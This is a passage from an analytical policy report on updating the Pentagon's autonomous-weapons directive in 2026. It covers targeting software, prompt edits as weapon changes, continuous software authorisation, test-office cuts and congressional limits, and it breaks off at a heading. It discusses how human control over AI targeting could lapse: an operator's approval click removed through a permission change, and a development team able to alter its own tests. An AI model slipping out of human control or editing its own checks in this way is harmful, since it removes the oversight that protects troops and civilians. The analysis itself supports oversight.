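The other clarification concerns AI agents. Tan takes the term "agentic warfare" from the company Scale AI, which uses it for systems that go beyond collecting information and can plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. Tan finds it unclear where these systems fall among the Pentagon's categories. Tan thinks the update should account for them and set out which weapon systems belong in which category, depending on how forces use them. The article doesn't propose wording for either change.

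Tan concedes that in future the weapon system "may not be the primary place that autonomy lies", because individual weapons could become parts of a larger mesh of connected platforms. Tan accepts that this could challenge definitions that focus on the weapon system, but still prefers to work within the existing categories.

Horowitz would leave the directive's text largely unchanged. In 2022, while the Pentagon was planning to revise the directive, he called its fundamental approach "sound", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. When the new version came out, he told reporters that its timing was due to a rule requiring directives to be renewed every ten years, Breaking Defense reported.

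By 2025 Horowitz thought the main problem was that people still misunderstood the policy. Many inside the Pentagon had believed that it prohibited autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups outside seemed to think the department was stockpiling killer robots. He wanted the department to explain more clearly that it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and he wanted officials to talk about human responsibility for the use of force instead of a "human in the loop". He suggested that it may be time to drop the language of loops altogether for these weapons. These recommendations would leave the definition unchanged, and Horowitz made them a year before NSPM-11 ordered an update. He was therefore defending the 2023 text, and his recommendations don't show what he would put in its successor.

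### Bondar and Mande's wider definition

Bondar and Mande accept that the definition depends on function, but they object that people read "weapon system" as the effector, the drone or munition that delivers the force. They would replace "weapon system" with "any agent", which could be in a munition or be "the software that commands one and directs the force". They would leave the rest of the definition nearly the same.

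This proposal distinguishes between two levels of autonomy, the lower of which is the individual platform. Most drones today need a constant link to a person and become useless when jamming, terrain or distance breaks it. A drone with autonomy on board could plan its route, navigate without GPS, find and identify its target and choose how to strike. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone that does all of this and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Tan, however, cites reports that the V2U already performs the whole sequence.

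The higher level is orchestration, the software that directs many platforms at once. It combines intelligence feeds into a shared picture, keeps aircraft out of each other's way, assigns tasks, and tracks where each drone is and whose it is. Bondar and Mande attribute the need for it to the scale of the war in Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine has about 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands a month. One strike by a small piloted drone can occupy three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. Bondar and Mande think only software can reduce that number, and they expect it eventually to handle everything from detecting a target to choosing and using the weapon.

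Their main example is Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software. Volunteers started it in 2016 as a digital map to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. It then gained functions one at a time, such as keeping drone flights apart, distinguishing friend from foe, streaming video with AI analysis and sending secure messages. It takes in data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and allied intelligence, and from civilians who report sightings through a chatbot. Dan Driscoll, the US Army Secretary, told senators that Delta connects every drone, sensor and shooting platform in a single network.

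This history shows how hard it can be to find the right moment for a review. If a program like Delta began to send drones at targets by itself, the change might come as one more update to software that officials had always regarded as a map. A similar problem arose with hardware. According to Human Rights Watch's 2023 review of the directive, critics had complained that early armed drones escaped proper review because forces first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance.

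Delta is weaker evidence that autonomous orchestration is already in use. In the typical Ukrainian strike that Bondar and Mande describe, a commander decides whether to engage. They predict that such software will "soon" select and engage targets without an operator, but they don't document a case in which it has.

The American example is the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and supports targeting. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a programme of record and, in effect, the central system in the Pentagon's plan to connect command and control across the services. Bondar and Mande use Maven mostly to show what the United States lacks. It provides a shared intelligence picture, but it doesn't plan missions, manage airspace or direct thousands of drones in real time. The services are also building their own systems on top of or alongside it, and each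 drone manufacturer supplies control software for its own drones.

In Schneider's interview, Horowitz described Maven as a dashboard for commanders that may produce increasingly specific recommendations. This worried him more than a rogue drone swarm, because senior leaders might trust the software more than its reliability justified, a problem known as automation bias. But he distinguished such software from autonomous weapons. He argued that a system that runs only in the cloud "almost by definition" cannot power an autonomous weapon, because a weapon that operates without human oversight generally has no data link.

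He was describing the technology of early 2026, and his generalisation is reasonable for weapons that fly into heavy jamming. But the definition doesn't mention data links. A drone with a perfect connection to a remote server would be part of an autonomous weapon if the server selected its targets and no operator intervened. If a former official who oversaw the 2023 revision starts from the munition when he applies the definition, Bondar and Mande are probably right that other officials do too.

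They urge the military to build an orchestration layer and start experimenting with autonomy now, arguing that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", and they do not intend the wider definition to slow adoption. They also think the change fits NSPM-11, which treats AI as a layered stack of technologies and requires that people be able to monitor and correct the AI systems themselves, as well as the munitions those systems direct.

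### Who decides whether software is a weapon

Even if the present definition covers targeting software, officials may never apply it. Services and agencies largely classify their own systems, and Scharre notes that the working group advising them is not a decision-making body. In 2023 Human Rights Watch called for more clarity about which person or agency decides whether a weapon needs a review.

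Owners have a reason to prefer a lighter category. Horowitz called the senior approvals "a huge bureaucratic lift" at a 2024 event recorded in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). Tan warns that contractors will often describe products in whatever terms win contracts, even if this leaves military personnel less clear about what the products do.

The 2023 revision helped with part of this. Scharre explains that the old acquisition process had no "box to check", so a weapon could pass through without anyone asking whether it needed the senior review. Owners should now record each exemption, and that record serves as the box.

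But this covers only weapon systems. If an owner decides that a targeting program is not a weapon system, the directive does not require the owner to record that decision. Unlike an exemption, the decision may therefore leave no written record.

Members of Congress already treat decision-support software as separate from weapons. Gallego's letter asks how the updated directive will prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, by semi-autonomous weapons "or targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". The full title of Coons and Reed's Senate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, likewise lists "autonomous weapon systems and artificial intelligence capabilities" separately. This suggests that informed readers don't assume the word "weapon" covers software that recommends targets, though it doesn't establish how the Pentagon classifies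 any program.

Separate purchases make the problem worse. Suppose the Army buys a planning program from one company and remotely directed drones from another. The program's owner has a planning tool and the drones' owner has a semi-autonomous weapon, so neither has an autonomous weapon to submit for review. The autonomous weapon exists only when a unit connects the two and lets the program send targets straight to the drones.

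The Army is working to make connections like these easier. In May 2026, at Fort Carson, it launched Operation Jailbreak, which Bondar and Mande describe as a hackathon where major contractors tried to make their systems communicate through open interfaces. Bondar and Mande don't report that anyone automated targeting there. But once two systems share an interface, automating the transfer of targets between them may take little more than a change of permissions.

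Defenders of the present text have a good legal argument that the modification rule in paragraph 1.2.c(1) already applies, because connecting the drones to the program turns a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. The rule applies whatever the owner of the planning program calls it. If officials miss this, the department could publish one sentence of guidance saying that software that selects targets for a weapon is part of the weapon system. That would fit Tan's request for clearer categories and achieve much of what Bondar and Mande want without a new definition.

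### The public record of senior reviews

The public record contains almost no reviews in which officials applied the definition to whole systems, though there should be some if they did so regularly. In 2019, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Three years later, when the directive was about ten years old, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had triggered the full process, according to FedScoop.

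Since then the answers have been vaguer. Human Rights Watch reported that the official who declined to discuss individual cases with campaigners in January 2023 said the department was "constantly having conversations" about whether particular weapons should go through review. That August a senior defence expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop that the department had "started that process" and indicated that the details were classified. This is the best public evidence that reviews began under the 2023 text, though it doesn't show that officials completed one. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had already developed lethal autonomous weapons. The annual reports to Congress should cover approvals, but there is no known public count.

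Breaking Defense gave two possible explanations for the 2019 statement. Either no proposed weapon had the features that require a review, or officials had waived the review for any that did. Horowitz's account of the confusion inside the Pentagon suggests a third possibility, that programme offices never proposed autonomous weapons because they thought the policy banned them. Owners may also have classified borderline systems as semi-autonomous, or as something other than weapons.

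The absence of reviews up to 2022 isn't good evidence that anyone evaded them, because the innocent explanations are plausible. The exemptions cover the defensive systems that the United States has used for decades. In early 2023 the most advanced autonomous programmes, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still experiments, which the directive doesn't regulate. In July 2026 Tan still knew of no reports that American forces had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon.

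The argument that the present definition is enough depends on officials drawing the boundary of a weapon system widely enough to include software that someone else may own. No public case shows them doing so for a program that directs drones. Aegis and Patriot are only partial precedents because the department developed each as an integrated weapon from the start.

### How much software the wider definition would cover

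Bondar and Mande describe the scope of their proposal in two very different ways. Their formal definition covers only agents that can select and engage targets by themselves, but they then write that the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction".

The second description could include a lot of ordinary command software. A program can lead to a kill by passing on a sighting of an enemy tank, clearing airspace for a bomber or moving ammunition to a gun. On this reading, much of Delta would fall under the directive, perhaps including the chatbot civilians use to report what they see.

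If all of this needed the senior review, the three high-ranking officials who conduct it could not keep up. Suppose a service updates an orchestration program every two weeks, and one update in five substantially changes how the program selects targets. That program alone would need about five reviews a year, with two stages each, whereas the entire department had not triggered any full reviews by 2022. Officials with that workload would probably read each case less carefully, including the most important ones.

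Horowitz also described the review as less demanding in 2025, when he wrote that it uses "a simple checklist" of existing rules and places no undue burden on a service. This is compatible with his earlier remark about a bureaucratic lift, because the criteria can be simple even if the signatures are hard to get. But a large number of software cases would require many more of those signatures.

Bondar and Mande could reply that their formal definition is the one that counts, and that it excludes map and messaging programs because they don't engage anything. They could also point out that semi-autonomous weapons already fall under the directive without needing the senior review. A new directive could treat software that recommends targets the same way, but Bondar and Mande don't propose this. Their paper doesn't include exemptions, thresholds or an estimate of the reviewers' workload, so it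 is hard to judge how much work their definition would add.

The narrower reading also has a drawback, since it leaves out Maven as Horowitz describes it. An officer who accepts fifty recommendations in an hour still counts as the person who selects the targets under both the present and proposed definitions. Automation bias could therefore increase without changing the system's category. The department would need rules about how people use recommendations, because redefining autonomous weapons can't solve this problem.

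### What officials would be approving

The disagreement is about what officials approve, and it predates general-purpose models. In a 2016 essay, Horowitz divided autonomous weapons into munitions, platforms and operational systems, which allowed for autonomy above the level of a single weapon. For a program that directs drones, officials could approve the drone or munition, the software that chooses targets, or the whole system of drones, software, sensors and links. Their choice affects which later edits count as changes to what they approved.

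| Later change | Approval covers the drone or munition | Approval covers the targeting software | Approval covers the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new prompt tells the model to attack a different type of vehicle | Approved object stays the same | Approved object changes | Approved object changes |
| A contractor fits a cheaper camera to the drones | Approved object changes | Approved object stays the same | Approved object changes |
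| A unit connects a second type of drone | The new drone is a separate object | Approved object stays the same | Approved object changes |
| A new setting removes the operator's approval click | Approved object stays the same | Depends on whether the permissions are part of the software | Approved object changes |

An approval for the drone alone is inadequate because it would miss the prompt and the approval click. An approval for the targeting software alone would miss the hardware, which also affects the risk. A model that identifies tanks reliably through one camera may fail with another, and a larger warhead endangers more people nearby. The Department of Defense requires reviewers to consider such risks to people and objects that are not targets, which they can't do for targeting software without knowing which weapons it will direct.

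Approving the whole system avoids both problems and is the best reading of the present text. This works well for twelve drones and one vehicle but badly for something on the scale of Delta, where the system includes nearly the whole army and changes every day as units add and lose equipment. For a system that large, officials would have to approve a smaller combination, such as one version of the targeting software with a list of permitted drones, sensors and missions.

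Both sides could accept such an approval, but they would make different people responsible for requesting it. The present rules depend on an autonomous weapon having an owner who submits it, so the owner of the drones has to recognise that outside software has made them autonomous. Under Bondar and Mande's definition, the software could itself be the autonomous weapon system, so its owner would have to submit it, possibly before a unit had connected it to any drone. This would matter little when one contractor supplies everything, but it would matter a lot for orchestration software that the department buys separately, where their proposal closes a gap.

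However, neither proposal has a rule for changes after approval, and the word "agent" introduces a new ambiguity with a general-purpose model. If the agent is only the model, someone can rewrite its prompt and give it new tools without creating a new agent. If the agent includes the scaffold, every prompt edit creates a slightly different agent, and officials still have to decide which edits need their approval.

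## The case for faster and delegated approval

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials worry more about how long any decision takes than about which edits need a senior one. Enemies keep changing their software, decoys and jamming. On this view, a slow review endangers the troops it is supposed to protect, because a force that waits months for permission to respond will lose soldiers and battles to one that doesn't.

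For example, suppose the senior officials approved configuration F of the infantry company's drones for attacks on tanks in open desert, and the enemy then sets out inflatable tanks that draw a third of the munitions. The contractor writes a fix in two days. If testing and approval take three months and the enemy changes the decoys every six weeks, each fix will be out of date when it arrives.

The directive may even reward inaction in this case, because the company needs no new approval if it leaves the software alone but may need two if the contractor alters the model to recognise the decoys. The officials could avoid this by writing the first approval broadly enough to cover new decoys, but they would have to think of it in advance.

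### The 30-day target for new models

Hegseth made the argument in an AI strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He wrote that "speed wins" and that the department should fear moving too slowly more than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. He wants units to try AI tools in the field, report back within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". The memo gives no battlefield case or figures to show how much harm slow updates have done, so the claim rests on its plausibility.

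In the memo, Hegseth also directed the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with AI companies so that forces can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for future model purchases. The 30-day target covers supply and does not require every system to install each new model, but the memo has no exception for weapons. One of its seven flagship projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents for work from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it).

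For the drones in F, a new model probably changes the system algorithms. If developers release a better model every four months, the weapon's owner would have to decide three times a year whether the new one differs substantially from the approved one. The owner would also have to finish any tests and senior reviews within the 30-day target.

Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes cybersecurity authorisations and "test and evaluation and certification". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he regards some of the tests themselves as obstacles, although he could mean that officials should remove obstacles to testing.

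The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The senior review is required by an internal directive rather than a statute, so the board could arguably waive it. But the directive gives that power to the Deputy Secretary, and only for urgent military need. The memo doesn't mention this rule, and there is no public sign that the board has tried to waive the review. The under secretary is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development.

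NSPM-11 followed in June with a similar adoption policy, and also ordered the update of the directive. The White House told national security agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". It gave them 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing procedures so they can quickly bring in models from several companies.

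However, the memorandum also requires testing, and it bars companies from materially modifying an AI system that troops depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". A contractor therefore can't send a new model to the drones on its own. The clause doesn't specify who in government must approve the change, or whether one approval can cover many later updates.

### Friendly fire and access to allied bases

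In his letter of 12 June, Gallego raised a risk of haste that Hegseth left out of his comparison. He argued that an update to the directive that significantly reduced safeguards would risk friendly fire against American and allied troops and harm to civilians, including people in countries that host American bases. After such an incident, a host government might restrict or revoke American access to its bases or airspace.

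Gallego thought this gave adversaries a reason to cause incidents. An enemy who tricks a hastily fielded drone into attacking an allied convoy could do far more damage than one who shoots it down, because the American military might lose an airfield as a result. He asked Hegseth whether the department had assessed this risk. He also asked whether and how often it briefs allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory.

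Gallego cited no incident of this kind, and he wrote before there was any new text to judge, so his letter is a warning about what a bad update could do. It doesn't show that slower approval is always safer. If the model in F starts to mistake an ally's vehicles for enemy tanks, a quick update could prevent the incident he fears. The risk to allies depends on what an update changes and how well it was tested, as well as how fast it arrives.

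### The guidance on Accelerated Mission Software

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) sets the rules for faster software updates. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, approved the instruction on 31 August, and it took effect on 8 September. It applies to all software throughout its life, whether the department develops it, buys it or has a contractor operate it. Software funded as research or as a prototype is exempt until it enters acquisition or operational use.

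The instruction implicitly includes weapons, since it covers firmware and embedded systems, meaning software built into equipment, and does not exempt weapons. It also makes the software acquisition pathway, a set of purchasing rules for frequent releases, the preferred route for buying software. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*, a guide from the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff, programmes can use this pathway for every type of system, including weapons.

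A prompt may also count as software. The instruction's definition includes "instructions, rules, routines" that cause a computer to perform a specific operation, which fairly describes a system prompt. On that reading, a contractor who edits the prompt for F is changing software and must test the change as such. The same should apply to a soldier who edits it in the command vehicle, though the instruction's procedures are designed for development teams and would be hard to follow there.

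The instruction tells defence organisations to treat testing and compliance checks as "continuous activities, not final gates" and to delegate decisions "to the lowest practical level". A person must still review and approve any change that an AI tool makes to safety-critical functions. For each AI capability, teams must also set measurable performance benchmarks, confirm before deployment that the system meets them, and keep monitoring them in operation.

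### How approval by process works

Under the usual method, a team finishes a version of its software and an official decides whether to let the department run it. That permission is called an authorisation to operate, and it mainly concerns cybersecurity. The September instruction calls for continuous authorisation, in which officials approve the way a team produces software:

1. Officials approve the team's pipeline, the chain of automated tools that builds, tests and delivers each new version.
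2. The team and the officials settle what evidence every release must produce, such as security scans, test results and a list of components.
3. An authorising official examines the arrangement and grants an authorisation that continues as long as the team keeps supplying the evidence.
4. A programmer makes a change, and the pipeline tests it and records the results.
5. If the change passes, the team releases it without a fresh decision by the official.
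6. The team monitors the software in use and restores an earlier version if the new one fails.

Testing every release has advantages over occasional large reviews. Each release goes through the same tests, including small ones that a busy official might approve without close examination. A fault is also easier to find when a release contains three changes rather than three hundred. The Defense Acquisition University gives once a year as the minimum release frequency on the software pathway, but a team with a good pipeline could release every week, which is too often for three of the department's most senior officials to examine the weapon each time.

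The directive's two senior approvals work differently at each step.

| Step | Approval by process | Senior review under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | Officials approve the team's tools and its plan for tests | Three senior officials approve the design and plans for one weapon |
| Before first operational use | An authorising official accepts the evidence and grants a continuing authorisation | Three senior officials approve that weapon after testing and a legal review |
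| A routine later release | The team releases it if it passes | No new approval if the weapon stays within the approved scope, but the owner must still test it |
| A release that lets a semi-autonomous weapon select targets | The team releases it if it passes, unless a test or rule forbids it | The weapon needs both approvals, except for exempt uses |
| During use | The team monitors performance and can restore an earlier version | The owner monitors for changes that require more testing |

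An authorising official mainly approves a team's methods and accepts the security risk of running the software it produces. The senior officials approve a particular weapon, including how it selects targets, the missions and places its owner intends it for, and the human judgment its design allows. A team can be excellent at writing secure, reliable software even if no one has decided that its drones should choose what to attack.

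Suppose the contractor's team has a continuous authorisation and changes the permissions to move the drones from C to E, in which the model attacks unless the operator vetoes within ten seconds. The automated tests confirm that the veto button works, the countdown lasts ten seconds and the radio messages are encrypted. E passes and could be on the drones that evening, although no test covers whether the model should be selecting targets at all.

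The team could add a test that fails any version in which a drone attacks a target the operator didn't select. That would be a useful safeguard, and faster than committee review. But a team that can change the permissions can often change the tests too, so someone outside the team would have to control this test.

A continuous authorisation doesn't legally replace the senior review. The Department of Defense describes the senior approvals as "supplementary" to the requirements in its other policies, so the company would still need them before using E on an attack mission. But an engineer could follow the September instruction closely and never learn that these approvals are required, because the instruction doesn't list Directive 3000.09 among its references.

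The two methods can work together if the senior officials approve a range of configurations and leave releases within that range to the team. The directive's rule on the scope of an approval already permits this. The team could then release the decoy fix in days, while a change that gave the drones a new type of target would go back to the officials. Under the present directive, the "lowest practical level" for a decision to let a weapon select its own targets is still the three senior officials.

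The software pathway may also fit AI less well than it fits ordinary programs. The department issued its rules for the pathway in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release. Lugo and Davis (2026) note in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* that AI systems depend on changing data and evolving models, which raises doubts about whether existing purchasing routes can keep pace.

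### Cuts to the independent test office

Approval by process shifts much of the burden from senior officials to testers, but in May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that affected the department's ability to field the best systems quickly.

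The testing office lost nearly 100 civilian posts, and troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" as a result, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. It also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

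The office had been trying to extend its oversight of fast programmes. In fiscal year 2024 it received $10.6 million to expand its work on the "middle tier", a purchasing route that skips some of the usual steps, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In a letter of 12 August (U.S. Senate, 2026), senators called the cuts "costly and reckless" and complained that Hegseth had given Congress no analysis to justify them.

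The services still carry out most weapons tests, while the office sets standards and checks the results. But when an autonomous weapon changes, the directive lets the office's director order extra tests for each new operating state. One of the office's representatives also sits on the working group that advises on senior reviews. The September instruction adds to the office's work by requiring it to adapt its test policies to software that changes constantly.

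The obvious reply is to automate testing, since a pipeline can run thousands of tests without more staff. The GAO has recommended that the department revise its test policies to require iterative testing, including the use of digital twins (virtual copies of equipment). The department fully agreed with seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations on testing, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

However, under the September instruction, testers should accept automated results only if they have "sufficient operational fidelity", meaning they are realistic enough. For the drones, somebody has to judge whether the simulated tanks and desert resemble real ones, which takes expertise that the GAO found in short supply.

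### Who would approve changes

The department is also reorganising the offices that might make these decisions. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. In September he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. The 2023 text gives neither a role in the senior review.

The command could still influence which changes reach the review. Vincent reports that the officials setting it up plan to discuss "acquisition and service-like authorities" for the command with Congress by 31 December. They wrote that if Congress doesn't pass legislation, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

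With such authorities, one headquarters might buy the drones, buy the software that directs them and order updates to both. This would help with the problem that when the drones and software have separate owners, neither has an autonomous weapon to submit for review. But the same headquarters would then decide whether its own updates needed outside approval, while under orders to adapt quickly. The head of Special Operations Command is already in a similar position under the directive, both developing weapons and submitting them for review. An updated directive would need to give the new command the same duty to submit.

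Hegseth could go further and have the directive rewritten so that a commander or portfolio manager grants the approvals. Vincent's account of the memo includes no such plan.

### Whether the policy has changed and what causes the delays

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

Two former officials doubted that the memorandum was a major change. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Horowitz said that beneath the rhetoric "there's a lot more continuity here than change", and that it makes sense to update the directive as technology changes. Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven and the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, didn't see "a dramatic break" and thought the memorandum emphasised the right things about testing and control. He thought 90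 days was enough for modest changes to the directive but too short to do a sweeping overhaul properly.

The text of NSPM-11 largely supports the two men's view. Besides the clause on vendors, it requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and it gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing them. But the two men were discussing that memorandum, and Hegseth's January memo is harder to describe as continuity. Shanahan also made his support for speed conditional on testing, warning that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen".

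The senior review may not cause much delay, which is another reason to doubt the case for faster approval. In earlier work, Horowitz blamed delays on misunderstandings of the policy, not on the review's checklist. He argued that the review can speed up use because troops are more willing to rely on a weapon that has passed it. Horowitz helped write the policy and has reason to defend it, but little in the public record contradicts him. No weapon had gone through the full process by 2022, so the review can't have delayed many software updates before then, except by discouraging people from proposing autonomous weapons.

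Counter-drone weapons are a good test of the argument because the threat changes quickly and officials have complained about delay. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, who said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". In November Hegseth issued a corrected version of his guidance. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as an attempt to reform the historically lengthy approvals for buying and fielding these weapons.

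Yet an operator-supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a base is already exempt from the senior review. Its owner may wait months for a contract, a cybersecurity authorisation or a place on a test range, but does not have to wait for the three officials. The decoy fix for F would probably not need a new senior review either, if the officials had approved a sensible scope. Faster testing would help both weapons, but delegating the senior approvals would help only when a change gave a weapon new autonomy or took it outside what the officials had approved.

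## The case for fixed legal limits

Faster approval would leave the Department of Defense in charge of its own rules, which some senators and human rights campaigners already consider too weak. Officials can waive the senior review or rewrite the directive without a vote, and a programmer can give a weapon new autonomy in an afternoon. A limit that exists only in the directive could therefore be lost through a change to either the software or the policy.

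The alternative is some limits that the department cannot change alone and that apply to a weapon in every configuration. They could come from an act of Congress, a contract with the model's supplier, or a treaty.

### What Congress already requires

Congress has mostly regulated what the Defense Department must report about autonomous weapons, and has left the department to decide what the weapons may do. Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or its successor. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws. The directive sets no expiry date for waivers,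 so requiring an estimate at least makes officials think about one. The section also adds legal reviews to the department's existing reports to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons.

A prompt change triggers none of this by itself. Suppose the infantry company switches its drones from configuration C, in which the operator picks each target, to F, in which the model attacks any vehicle of a given type. If the company treats the new prompt as an ordinary order, nobody requests a waiver or notifies Congress. The duty to notify applies only when someone recognises that the weapon needs the senior review and officials decide to skip it.

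It may not cover every way of skipping the review either. If Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board waived the review on its own authority, the department could argue that this was not a waiver "under" the directive. A new directive could also drop the senior review entirely, leaving nothing to waive, although the department would still have to tell the committees about the new text.

### The Senate's proposals for 2027

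The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June with its version of the defence act for fiscal year 2027. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would write the directive's review process into law and set requirements for the systems. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would also have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

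The Senate bill would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also make the Pentagon's independent test office responsible for ensuring that systems work as expected against enemies who adapt. The department's latest budget request, however, would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, sponsored an amendment requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Liang attributes most of the committee's language to Coons and Reed's bill, and substantial parts to one by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) that the amendment would effectively override President Trump's order to rewrite the directive, because it would stop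 the department from removing people from the kill chain.

That overstates what the amendment would do. A new directive could not drop a review that a statute required, but the committee kept the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which allows weapons to select and engage targets without an operator. Liang notes that the committee largely endorsed such weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

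The proposals had not become law by mid-October, the latest date for which the bill's progress is clear. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). On 15 October, Cooper and Burke were still comparing that version with the Senate committee's text (*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). That month, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to put robust limits in the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

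Negotiators from the two chambers could easily drop the Senate's requirements. The version that the House Armed Services Committee approved in June would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave most of the details to the department.

### How the Senate's rules would apply to a prompt

If Congress wrote the senior review into law, the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive it, because the board can waive only requirements that no statute sets. But the law would not necessarily make it clearer which changes require a review. If Congress copied the directive's clause on modified weapons word for word, the company could still argue that a new sentence in the prompt does not change the "system algorithms".

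The design requirements would be more useful, because they apply no matter how a weapon came to be configured as it is. If someone edits the permissions so that the operator can no longer stop the drones, the weapon is illegal even if nobody considers the edit a substantial modification. Configuration E is a harder case, because its veto is a method of intervention, but ten seconds may be too short for the operator to use it.

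Record-keeping could also help with prompts. In F, much of the logic for choosing targets is in the prompt, so the owner would probably have to save each version of the prompt along with the choices the model made under it. An investigator could then find out when someone added the instruction to treat uncertain vehicles as hostile. Without these records, the incident repository would be much less useful, because it would show that a near miss had happened but not which configuration was running.

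Kelly's phrase might also cover edits that a commander doesn't know about. A commander cannot exercise responsibility for the drones' attacks if a contractor has removed the approval click without telling them. The same edit would probably be acceptable if the commander had ordered it, so the rule would encourage disclosure without limiting autonomy much.

The committee's text includes one absolute limit, which prohibits the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". No prompt or earlier approval could make that use legal, and nobody would have to decide whether a change was substantial. But the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so changing a model's prompt from summarising intelligence to recommending nuclear targets would not break the rule.

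### Anthropic's refusal

A supplier can set limits without waiting for Congress, as Anthropic tried to do. On 9 January, Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reports that Anthropic, which already supplied Claude to the department, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

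Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models were too unreliable. Human Rights Watch has a broader objection and wants a treaty to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

On 27 February Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), he then quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, which agreed to "any lawful use". Liang calls the department's actions against Anthropic coercive and unprecedented.

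Human Rights Watch also wrote that the department's January memo had "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment. This is doubtful, because the requirement is in Directive 3000.09, which was still in force after January. The president didn't order an update to the directive until June.

When a contract permits "any lawful use", the content of the law matters more. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, so lawful uses include them as long as forces obey the law of war. The department could argue that using a weapon without the senior review would break its policy but still be lawful. If Congress wrote the review into law, every contract with this phrase would in effect include it. A supplier can accept the phrase and still build safeguards into the model or the service, so the phrase alone doesn't determine what OpenAI's models will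 do.

A reasonable argument for the department's position is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. Nobody voted for Anthropic's executives, and if each supplier set its own limits, a commander might have to plan around several sets of rules in one operation. But a company that refuses to sell its product for one purpose leaves the government free to buy from someone else, as it quickly did here. The argument also supports a vote in Congress more than it supports a directive that appointed officials can rewrite.

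### What a supplier can see

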